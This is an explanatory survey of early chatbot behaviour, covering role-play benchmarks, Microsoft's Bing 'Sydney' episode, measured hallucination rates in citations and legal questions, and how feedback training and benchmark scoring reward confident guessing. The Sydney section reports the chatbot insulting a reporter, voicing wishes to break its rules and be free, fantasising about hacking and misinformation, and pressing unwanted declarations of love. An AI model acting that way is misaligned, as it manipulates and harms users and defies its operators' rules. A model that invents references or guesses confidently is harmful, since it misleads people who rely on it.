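| LLaMA 7B, base model | 12.9 | 12.3 | 25.5 |

GPT-4's lead is partly circular because GPT-4 wrote RoleBench's responses to general requests, so a system could score well by sounding like GPT-4. GPT-3.5 wrote the questions and answers about the characters' lives, which may have helped the LLaMA model that trained on such material. Character.AI had neither advantage. When people judged the responses, that LLaMA model still won 52.0% of its comparisons, against 30.2% for Character.AI and 23.4% for Vicuna. A small model could therefore play roles fairly well with the right training data.

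Expert reviewers also checked a sample of the RoleBench responses. Every one addressed the request, 84% reflected the character's style and personality, and 77% also conveyed the character's knowledge correctly and elegantly. These figures overstate how well the models stayed in character, because the researchers had first removed responses in which the model refused or revealed that it was an AI. They had also checked that GPT-4 knew each character well, so the results are little guide to how well models play obscure or newly invented ones.

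Single questions also miss failures that develop during a conversation. Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2025) criticised earlier benchmarks for reducing role-play to isolated questions and answers, and built *RMTBench*, which has 80 characters and more than 8,000 rounds of dialogue. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025) tested 24 models on six benchmarks and found that large models were still weak at advanced role-play. It also found that step-by-step reasoning, which had greatly improved ChatGPT's arithmetic, could make role-play worse.

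### Bing Chat and the Sydney persona

Microsoft had been working on a chatbot codenamed Sydney for years. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* says the company began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models. In November 2022, a user in India complained to Microsoft about a version of Sydney that had become hostile. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) takes its title from that exchange.

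Microsoft opened the new Bing to testers on 7 February 2023, presenting it as a "copilot for the web" that would help with complex searches. Users soon published its codename and hidden instructions, and began to report insults and threats from the chatbot. In a long conversation with Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter for the Associated Press, Bing complained about news coverage of its mistakes and, according to the agency's story in the Arizona Daily Star, denied making them. It then called O'Brien short, ugly and unathletic, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin (GBH, 2023).

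The best-known conversation took place on the evening of 14 February. Roose (2023), in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, described two hours of chat for *The New York Times*, which also published the transcript. The order of events matters for explaining what happened:

1. The chatbot introduced itself as Bing and declined to reveal its rules. Asked whether it wanted to change any of them, it said no. Asked what new ability it would like, it chose seeing images and videos.
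2. Roose brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that they hide. Bing summarised the idea from web search results and said it did not know whether it had one. It then suggested that its shadow self might be the part that wanted to see images or change its rules.
3. Roose repeated those two wishes and asked it to be "as unfiltered as possible". Bing warned that the result would not be "the real me", then listed wishes, among them to be free, to break its rules and to be alive.
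4. Further questions drew out fantasies about hacking and spreading misinformation. When a reply mentioned making a deadly virus, a safety filter apparently deleted it.
5. After about an hour, the chatbot wrote that its name was Sydney and that it loved Roose. It insisted that he was unhappily married, although he said otherwise and tried to change the subject.
6. Roose asked for help buying a rake. The chatbot gave sensible advice with links, then went back to declaring its love.

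Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, published a little over a week after the launch, reported that sessions of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive or provoke replies outside its "designed tone". One reason it gave was that a long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering. Another was that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft also said that 71% of ratings for Bing's AI-powered answers were positive, and that it had not fully foreseen people using the chatbot for "social entertainment".

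On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns, users had to start a new, empty conversation, which removed any character that had built up. Microsoft said most people found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It later relaxed the limits.

### Why did Bing behave this way?

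Microsoft's explanation fits the timing of the worst replies, which came late in long conversations, but it fits their content less well. Roose's messages were friendly and contained no declarations of love for the model to copy. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose he did not know why the chatbot had declared its love, though he thought the length and range of the conversation might have contributed.

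Shanahan and colleagues attribute the content to stories in the training data. Rejected lovers and machines that rebel against their makers are familiar characters in fiction, so a conversation that resembles such a story can lead a model to continue it. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, likewise reads the conversation as improvised theatre. The transcript supports this account well up to the third step. The chatbot's first "dark" wishes were things it had already discussed with Roose, and it produced the full list only after he asked for a performance. The declaration of love is harder to trace to anything he wrote. But once it appeared, each further message about love made the chatbot more likely to continue as the same character, even after the conversation had turned to rakes.

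The role-play account does not explain why Bing seemed so much more prone to hostility than ChatGPT, which had learned from much the same kinds of text. The difference points to training. Narayanan suggested several possible explanations, reprinted in an article by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in Communications of the ACM. Microsoft might have found ChatGPT's filter too annoying for a search engine, left it off during the trial to get more feedback, or expected written instructions to be enough. Marcus added that Microsoft might have tried to reuse RLHF from an older model and found it did not work on the new one.

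Other observers suggested that the model had learned from sample conversations but had gone through little or no RLHF. On this view, Microsoft had an assistant persona that held in ordinary searches, but lacked the training that would have pulled the model back to it after a strange exchange. Several facts are consistent with this:

- Bing was running on an early version of GPT-4. A partly trained model could have been more capable than ChatGPT and less predictable.
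- Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering, said in the launch presentation that the company was working with OpenAI to improve the model through further training. She also described simulated conversations in which the model played a hostile user. She did not mention RLHF.
- OpenAI had warned Microsoft early in 2023 against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without more training, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*.

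Insufficient training is the most plausible reason for the difference from ChatGPT, though this evidence doesn't prove that Microsoft skipped RLHF. A speaker may leave a method out of a short presentation, and "more training" could mean many things. Insufficient training is also compatible with the other explanations, since it would leave the model able to play more characters, and a long conversation would give it more time to shift into one of them.

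Web search may have made matters worse. The pages Bing found could include new stories about Sydney's odd behaviour, and their text became part of what the model continued. Asking about Sydney could therefore have given the model a description of the character to play. How often this happened is unknown.

Scott said that such conversations would be "impossible to discover in the lab", but the complaint from India suggests that Microsoft could have found the problem before the launch. A manager on the Bing team first wrote that Sydney had run for a year with no negative feedback like this, but later acknowledged that the team had apparently missed some cases, as Semafor reported.

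### Taking a role for a self

In 2022 Google fired an engineer, Blake Lemoine, after he claimed that its LaMDA model was sentient. Roose had dismissed the claim. He knew that such models predict words, and he did not think Sydney was sentient either, but he still had trouble sleeping after talking to it. People have long tended to see a mind behind a computer's fluent replies, which is known as the Eliza effect after a 1960s chatbot. Shanahan and colleagues warn that this tendency leaves naive or vulnerable users open to emotional manipulation.

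On their account, Lemoine mistook a character's words for testimony from the system that produced them. Depending on the conversation so far, a model can write equally convincing speeches by a machine that fears death and by one that feels nothing, so neither speech is good evidence about what the model is. For the same reason, they reject the idea that Sydney was Bing's true self, which Microsoft had hidden behind a polite persona. In their view, a base model has no authentic voice of its own.

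A hostile character can still do harm when the chatbot is only playing a role. Sydney could write about hacking computers but could not hack them. Shanahan and colleagues point out that once a chatbot can send email or use other tools, it matters much less whether it is really acting for itself or only playing a character that does.

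## How often did they make things up?

Invented details are welcome in stories and role-play, but early chatbots also put them in summaries, reading lists and court filings. Researchers call these details hallucinations. How often they appeared varied widely by task. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) measured rates for GPT-4 from 4% on some tasks to 86% on others. The rate also depends on which of two meanings of "hallucination" the researchers used.

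### Two meanings of hallucination

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. In a closed-domain hallucination, the user tells the model to use only a supplied text, but the model adds information that isn't in it. In an open-domain hallucination, the model confidently states something false about the world without reference to any supplied text.

Ouyang and colleagues published a sample that shows a closed-domain hallucination. The prompt contained part of a recipe for stuffed zucchini and asked for a shopping list. InstructGPT listed eight zucchini, a pound of ground beef and one small onion, although the recipe gave no amounts for any of them. It also added a baking time and temperature that were not in the prompt. These details are closed-domain hallucinations because the recipe does not support them, even though the amounts are sensible and the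 baking time may be right. Conversely, if a newspaper article contains a false claim, a faithful summary will repeat it without any closed-domain hallucination.

The rate of one kind is therefore a poor guide to the rate of the other. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) points out that avoiding one kind can even cause the other, because when a user's prompt contains a mistake, the model has to either repeat the mistake or contradict the prompt. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations, but only 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones.

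OpenAI's labellers checked how InstructGPT and GPT-3 responded to customers' prompts that supplied a text, such as requests for a summary. They found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's responses and 41% of GPT-3's. Both figures combine results from models of three sizes, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters, and count a response once no matter how many invented details it contains.

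### What TruthfulQA measured

Ouyang and colleagues tested for falsehoods about the world with *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Most of the questions invite a popular misconception. One asks what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3 model answered only, "You smash a mirror." The largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. A base model is likely to repeat this superstition because people often write about it. Larger models were generally less truthful on this test, though they did better on ordinary trivia questions with the same form.

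The researchers first wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without trying them on the model. More than half the test's questions are therefore ones that GPT-3 had sometimes answered incorrectly.

An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model could score 100% by replying "No comment" every time. The test therefore also records whether each answer is informative. With its best prompt, GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of questions, but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A person with internet access who answered 250 of the questions scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures.

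The table compares InstructGPT with GPT-3 on this test. Trained models, not people, did this scoring, and the figures are percentages.

| Model size (parameters) | GPT-3, true | InstructGPT, true | GPT-3, true and informative | InstructGPT, true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 31.2 | 29.7 | 19.3 | 28.5 |
| 6 billion | 22.0 | 47.6 | 18.6 | 46.4 |
| 175 billion | 28.4 | 71.2 | 25.1 | 68.9 |

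Ouyang and colleagues described the improvement in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In their summary, they say that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. In their results section, which relies on human judgements, they call the gains "small but significant" and add that the 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. The automatic scores for the two larger models support the claim in the summary. The smallest model's answers were true slightly less often than GPT-3's, but more often both true and informative. It is fairly safe to say that the larger models improved, but the size of the improvement depends on who or what did the scoring.

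GPT-3 had been used to select some of the questions, which may have biased the comparison against it. On the 380 questions that were not selected this way, the larger InstructGPT models still did better than GPT-3, and their lead was only a couple of percentage points smaller.

Lin and colleagues warned that their questions did not come from real users, so the scores could overstate or understate how truthful a model would be in practice. The test also focuses on popular myths. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023) distinguishes errors that a model may have picked up from its training data, such as the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, from text with no basis in that data. Most of the nonexistent books and articles that chatbots cited did not appear in anything people had written, so the test could not measure how often chatbots invented them.

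### Invented references

Walters and Wilder tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the first week of April 2023 for *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023). They had each model write a short literature review on each of 42 topics, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge and the health effects of e-cigarettes. The prompt asked for about 2,000 words and at least five scholarly sources. The 84 reviews contained 636 references, and Walters and Wilder searched for each one in library catalogues, research databases and publishers' websites. They counted a reference as real if an existing work closely matched its title and authors, even when other details were wrong.

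| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of references | 222 | 414 |
| Fabricated, all types | 55% | 18% |
| Fabricated journal articles | 73% | 18% |
| Fabricated books | 23% | 8% |
| Fabricated book chapters | 70% | 70% |
| Real references with a substantive error | 43% | 24% |

Only about 26% of GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's were both real and free of errors (last row). The most common errors in references to real works were in numbers, such as the year, volume or pages. GPT-4 was clearly better overall, but it did no better on book chapters. The chapter figures are less certain because the reviews cited only 33 chapters in total.

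The invented references were hard to spot. Only 2% of the invented articles were attributed to invented journals, so the journal's name would rarely have given a reader reason for suspicion. Every work the reviews cited was at least broadly relevant to the review's topic.

Walters and Wilder list six earlier studies, most of them on GPT-3.5, in which 17% to 94% of references were fabricated. The 94% comes from just 18 references in geography. Across all six studies, 51% of 732 references were fabricated.

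The rate can also depend on what counts as a fabricated reference. In *ChatGPT as Research Scientist* (2024), GPT-4 invented 5.4% of the 500 references it presented as real, compared with 36% for GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 also produced many references that it openly described as fictional. Counting such references raises its rate to 23% and GPT-3.5's to 39%. For GPT-4, the 5.4% figure is a better measure of how often it misled users, and the 23% figure of how often it failed to supply a real source.

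A later study gives a rate close to GPT-4's in 2023. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews on mental disorders in June 2025. It fabricated 35 of 176 references, or 19.9%. This does not show that OpenAI made no progress in two years, because the studies differed in several ways:

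- Linardon and colleagues asked for at least 20 references per review instead of five, and preferred work from the last ten years. A longer and more restricted list may push a model beyond the works it can reproduce.
- Their topics were narrower. GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which has attracted much less research. Had they asked only about depression, GPT-4o would have looked three times as reliable as GPT-4.
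- They found errors in 45% of the real references, but they also checked digital object identifiers, the codes that link to an article online. These were the most common error, and Walters and Wilder did not list them among the errors they counted.

Of the 33 identifiers that GPT-4o attached to nonexistent works, 21 led to a real article on an unrelated subject, so a working link did not prove that the reference was genuine.

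### Court cases that did not exist

The best-known invented references were to court decisions. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against the airline in New York, his lawyers filed a brief in March 2023 citing decisions that the airline's lawyers could not find. One of the passenger's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had got them from ChatGPT. He had also asked the chatbot whether one of the cases was real, and it had said yes.

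On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to each real judge to whom ChatGPT had attributed an invented opinion. Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool for assistance was not inherently improper. He sanctioned the lawyers for failing to check the cases and for standing by them after the court had questioned whether they existed.

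To measure how common such inventions were, Dahl and colleagues drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the US federal courts and put more than 800,000 queries to four models. The queries covered 14 types of question, from the simplest, such as which court had decided a case or who had written the opinion, to harder ones, such as whether two decisions agreed or what legal principle a case had established.

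Across all questions with a known answer, hallucination rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, with GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 in between. The rates varied much more between types of question. These percentages are for Supreme Court cases, with three worked examples in the prompt.

| Question | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a real case? | 18.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 100 |
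| Which court decided it? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Did it affirm or reverse the lower court? | 45.2 | 49.6 | 50.1 | 50.2 |
| When was it overruled? | 72.5 | 97.6 | 87.0 | 98.4 |
| Who wrote the majority opinion? | 79.9 | 83.0 | 85.9 | 88.1 |
| Name a case that it cites | 82.8 | 91.6 | 95.3 | 99.3 |

The researchers asked only about real cases, so a model that always answered yes to the first question would get a perfect score. The models tended to say yes, except for Llama 2, which denied that any of the cases existed. The second question was easy because the citation in the prompt showed that the case came from the Supreme Court. When cases came from one of the 94 federal district courts, GPT-4 named the wrong court 83% of the time. The third question has only two possible answers, so a rate of 50% is no better than guessing.

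Dahl and colleagues did not count declining to answer as a hallucination, which can greatly affect the measured rate. When they asked GPT-3.5 for a quotation from an appeals court opinion, its hallucination rate was 0% with a plain question and 100% with three examples in the prompt. Most likely, it declined to quote until it had examples of what a quotation should look like.

Some of the harder questions had no answer key. The researchers asked each of these twice, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and had GPT-4 check whether the two answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one had to be wrong. GPT-4 contradicted itself about the central holding, the principle that a case establishes, in 60% of Supreme Court cases. This method gives only a minimum error rate, because it misses mistakes that a model repeats. When asked what happened to a case after the Supreme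 Court's decision, GPT-4 contradicted itself just 8% of the time. It usually replied that the litigation had ended there, although the Court often sends cases back to a lower court.

Dahl and colleagues tested knowledge of particular cases, while earlier legal tests, such as the bar exam GPT-4 had passed, mostly examined reasoning. They also drew their cases at random from more than a century of decisions. Lawyers are more likely to ask about important cases, and the models did better on those. The 58% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often GPT-4 would have misled a lawyer in practice, but it is a good reason not to trust an unfamiliar case without looking it up.

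**False premises.** Users sometimes ask about things that never happened. In one publicised example, ChatGPT supplied a dissent by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that established a right to same-sex marriage, although she had been in the majority. Dahl and colleagues tested for this by asking about dissents that judges had not written, and by asking in what year the Supreme Court had overruled cases that it had never overruled.

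| False premise (Supreme Court cases) | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge dissented | 69.1% | 33.8% | 99.0% | 0% |
| The court overruled the case | 53.1% | 82.1% | 100% | 2.7% |

GPT-4 accepted false claims that a judge had dissented about twice as often as GPT-3.5, even though it made fewer mistakes overall. Llama 2 had low rates, but it often rejected the question by falsely claiming that the case or the judge did not exist, so its rates do not show that it knew the law better. People without legal training are the most likely to start from a mistaken premise, and they are also the people a free legal assistant could help most.

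### Why the rates differ so much

A chatbot's error rate depends on whether researchers count whole answers or the individual points within them. In Google's first demonstration of Bard, in February 2023, the prompt asked which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old. Bard gave three points, the last of which was that the telescope had taken the very first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had done that in 2004. Webb took its own first picture of such a planet in 2022, so changing a few words would have made the claim true. Bard's error rate here was 100% counted by answer and 33% counted by point.

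Ravichander and colleagues count facts. Software splits each response into separate facts and checks them against a reference source. The hallucination score is then

$$H=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{u_i}{n_i}$$

- $N$ is the number of responses in which the model attempted an answer.
- $n_i$ is the number of facts in response $i$.
- $u_i$ is the number of those facts that the source does not support.

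The rate of made-up content can be much higher when counted by response than by statement. On the general-knowledge questions in *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024), ChatGPT made something up in 47% of its responses but in only 13% of its individual statements.

**Which questions the researchers chose.** *The Dawn After the Dark* used general-knowledge questions on which ChatGPT was likely to hallucinate, and it warns that its rates may far exceed those in ordinary use. Some of HALoGEN's requests also invite invention, by asking for scientific references that support a false claim or for an account of a meeting between two people whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and the engineer James Watt. Its nine tasks also include summaries, biographies and computer code. A model's results on one task were a poor predictor of its results on the others. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about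 equally factual on the tasks that called for an answer, whereas GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 in the study of references.

Chatbots made things up less often about well-known mental disorders and court cases than about obscure ones. Dahl and colleagues ranked Supreme Court cases by how central they were in the network of citations between cases. For GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, hallucinations fell sharply among roughly the top 10%. All the models did worse on appeals courts than on the Supreme Court, and worst on district courts, where most federal lawsuits begin. They also made more mistakes about the oldest and newest Supreme Court cases than about those from the 1950s and 1960s. A user who tested a chatbot on famous cases would therefore have overestimated its knowledge of obscure ones.

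Most of these rates are for models that answered without searching. A search can supply a real reference or reveal that a case does not exist, but it can also introduce new errors. Dahl and colleagues note that a legal search tool has to detect when a court has overruled a decision, or when courts in different regions disagree. Otherwise the chatbot may cite a real case that is no longer good law.

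### Questions about things that do not exist

Models still made things up in 2026, particularly when the question assumed that something nonexistent was real. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", by recombining parts of real ones. They kept only names that did not appear in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, then counted any answer that treated the named thing as real.

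The wording of the question made a large difference. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly accepted about 6% of invented technical terms when the researchers asked whether the term existed, but 42% when they asked what it meant. For invented events, places and creative works, the rates were 9% and 31%. The older Gemini 3.5 Flash had lower rates in seven of the eight comparisons between the two models.

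Although the names are artificial, the results are relevant to ordinary questions because models treated rare but real subjects much as they treated invented ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the rate at which models declined to answer about invented things correlated strongly with the rate for rare things (0.78), but only weakly with the rate for common things (0.31). A later web search suggested that 4.6% of the names checked might exist, but removing them did not change the findings.

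Jung and Gonen noticed that the consumer versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude often avoid these mistakes because they search the web first and find nothing. Searching works less well for a rare subject that has a few pages about it. Hospitals and other organisations with confidential data may also be unable to let a model search.

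## Why did human feedback leave confident errors, long answers and flattery?

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it warned that the chatbot's plausible but wrong answers would be hard to fix, for three reasons:

- Reinforcement learning had "no source of truth", so nothing in it checked a response against the facts.
- Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly.
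- Demonstrations misled the model. The ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but the people writing the demonstrations went by what they themselves knew.

A model cannot perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, so making it more cautious also makes it withhold some correct answers. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A more cautious version might say "I don't know" to 20 of the 30 questions the original got wrong, but also to 15 of the 70 it got right. Errors would fall from 30 to 10, and correct answers from 70 to 55. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

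### How correct answers can teach guessing

The problem with demonstrations is less obvious, since most of the answers that labellers wrote were presumably correct. John Schulman, who led ChatGPT's development, explained it in a lecture on 19 April 2023, later the subject of a podcast episode, Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. As The Decoder summarised it, the argument runs as follows:

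1. A base model stores many facts while it learns to predict text. Training it on demonstrations mainly teaches it what to do with those facts.
2. Suppose a demonstration asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". The model has already stored this, so it learns to answer with what it knows.
3. Another demonstration asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and gives the answer "Solo". If the base model never learned that fact, the example teaches it to produce a title without knowing one.
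4. The opposite mistake is possible too. A demonstration of "I don't know" teaches the model to withhold an answer if it had in fact stored one.

Labellers could not avoid these mistakes, because they could not see which facts the model had stored.

Goldberg (2023) argued in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that the example does little harm or good if the model only memorises that the film is called *Solo*. But developers want a model to generalise from its examples, and this one teaches it to make things up. In principle, reinforcement learning avoids the problem because the model writes its own answers and invented ones tend to score badly, provided the scorer can recognise them.

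One reader of Goldberg's post objected that in OpenAI's own tests, InstructGPT models trained only on demonstrations made up fewer details than those trained with RLHF. Another reader replied that this was true only of the largest model. The tests counted details in the answers that weren't in the text supplied in the prompt, so they are weak evidence about questions that a model answers from memory.

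The other objection was that training adjusts the whole network, so the model might learn the new fact. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this by varying how many of the training examples contained facts new to the model. The model learned those examples much more slowly than examples that matched what it already knew. As it learned them, its false statements increased linearly. Both sides were therefore partly right, because a model can learn a new fact this way but becomes less reliable about the facts it had before.

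*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes another experiment that suggests how the habit spreads. When a model could not answer a question, it imitated the responses that its training had paired with unfamiliar questions.

Schulman's proposed remedy was to use demonstrations to show the model how to express doubt, question a premise or admit a mistake, and then use reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. He thought this could work for short questions, because models seemed able to estimate whether they knew a simple answer. Long responses were harder because they usually mix true and false statements, and a ranking shows which of two responses a labeller preferred, but not how much more accurate it was.

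### Errors that begin in the base model

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue on statistical grounds that base models would state falsehoods even if their training text contained none. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, but a model cannot work out a birthday it has not seen, because birthdays follow no pattern. It has still learned that sentences about birthdays contain dates. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

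They formalise this by comparing two tasks, writing a valid statement and judging whether a statement is valid:

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the error rate on the question "is it valid?", for an even mix of valid statements and random errors. The model's own probabilities supply the judgement: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability.
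- $|V|$ is the number of valid statements and $|E|$ the number of plausible false ones. For a birthday the ratio is tiny, because 364 dates are wrong.
- $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration, which is normally small in a base model.

If the model's probabilities cannot separate true birthdays from false ones at all, the judgement is wrong half the time, and the formula gives a share of false statements close to 100%. The researchers also derive a rule of thumb for facts without a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The rule fits the finding that chatbots made more mistakes about obscure court cases than about famous ones.

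The rule fits invented references less well. In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that other pages usually mention a published work several times, so the rule predicts few such errors. They suggest instead that neural networks store titles less well than databases do.

None of this makes false statements inevitable in a finished chatbot. A program that looked up a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never state a falsehood. Why, then, did further training not teach chatbots to say "I don't know" more often?

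### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a wrong answer also earns nothing, so a model with any chance of being right does better on average by guessing.

Taking points off for errors changes this. Suppose an error costs three points, and $p$ is the probability that the model's answer is right. The average score for answering is

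$$p-3(1-p)=4p-3$$

This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only if $p$ is more than 75%.

| Chance of being right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, three points off | Better choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 | "I don't know" |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | "I don't know" |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |

A penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, so a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of nine points. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses.

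OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows how much scoring matters by comparing two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and gave no specific answer to the other 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if a right answer earned one point and an error lost three, it would average −2.01 per question and the newer model −0.56. A program that always replied "I don't know" would score zero and beat both, though neither model had been told of any penalty.

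In the 2026 work, Kalai and colleagues told models about the penalty for errors. They also tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model generates two answers and declines to respond if they disagree. On ordinary questions, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered every model's accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the question stated that errors would count against the model, the safeguard improved all four models' scores. Without it, all four still answered too often and scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine points.

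The arithmetic in this argument is correct, but it only partly explains how the early chatbots behaved. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on labellers' rankings, not on benchmark scores, so benchmarks could have influenced it only through the developers' choice of models and methods. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models. If they score confident, detailed responses more highly than accurate ones, training will favour invented details. Reward models influenced ChatGPT more directly than benchmarks did.

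Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state how confident they want a chatbot to be, so a test that announces its penalties is less like ordinary use. They add that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores hedged answers such as "I would guess". Web search helps, but a model that finds nothing still has the same incentive to guess.

### Rewarding a model for stopping

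Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that the simplest way to reward "I don't know" during training, an obvious remedy for confident errors, often fails. They gave a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an amount in between for a safe alternative. In one test, a small program had to solve a maze or retreat to a safe square. It soon retreated every time when the reward for retreating was 0.3 or more, and almost stopped retreating when the reward was 0.1.

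The cause is that this kind of training works by comparing attempts with different outcomes. Once nearly every attempt ends in a retreat, there is little left to compare, and the program hardly changes any more. Arora and colleagues instead maximise

$$(1-c)\log p_S+c\log(1-p_E)$$

Here $p_S$ is the probability of success, $p_E$ is the probability of an error, and $c$ sets how strongly the training favours caution. As $p_S$ approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so training keeps pushing the model to solve the problem.

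On problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, the most cautious setting cut a language model's errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and its successes by 3.1 percentage points. The ordinary model solved at most 21% of the problems, so it lost at least a seventh of its correct answers. That loss is still small compared with the number of wrong answers avoided.

Training can instead reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. In a method that Arora and colleagues used for comparison, the model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. It receives a reward of $1-(1-q)^2$ if the answer is right and $-q^2$ if it is wrong. The reward for a wrong answer is therefore $-0.81$ at 90% confidence but only $-0.01$ at 10% confidence.

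Both methods require a way to tell which answers are correct. Contest mathematics has an answer key, the source of truth that OpenAI lacked in 2022, but most requests to a chatbot still have nothing equivalent.

### What feedback did to calibration

A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Researchers usually measure miscalibration by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

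OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* compared the model before and after feedback training, using multiple-choice questions. The base model's probabilities for the options were very well calibrated, with an error of 0.007. After training, the error was 0.074, about ten times as large. This probably happened because training favours the best-scoring response, which also makes a model's writing less varied. Suppose a model gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B 40%. Choosing A every time earns the highest average reward, so training pushes the probability of A towards 100%, even though A is still right only 60% of the time.

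This loss of calibration does not by itself prove that feedback training made GPT-4 less truthful, because the formula for base models implies that a model that never states falsehoods must also have lost one kind of calibration. But it did make GPT-4's probabilities a less accurate guide to whether an answer was right. This affected programs that read the probabilities, which most users never saw.

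In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked the model how confident it was, which any user can do. They compared this with asking each question ten times and using the share of responses that gave the most common answer as the confidence. The table shows calibration errors on 1,000 trivia questions and on TruthfulQA, the test built around popular misconceptions. For the last column, the model gave four possible answers with a probability for each, and the researchers used the one it rated most likely.

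| Model | TriviaQA, repeated sampling | TriviaQA, stated | TruthfulQA, repeated sampling | TruthfulQA, stated | TruthfulQA, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
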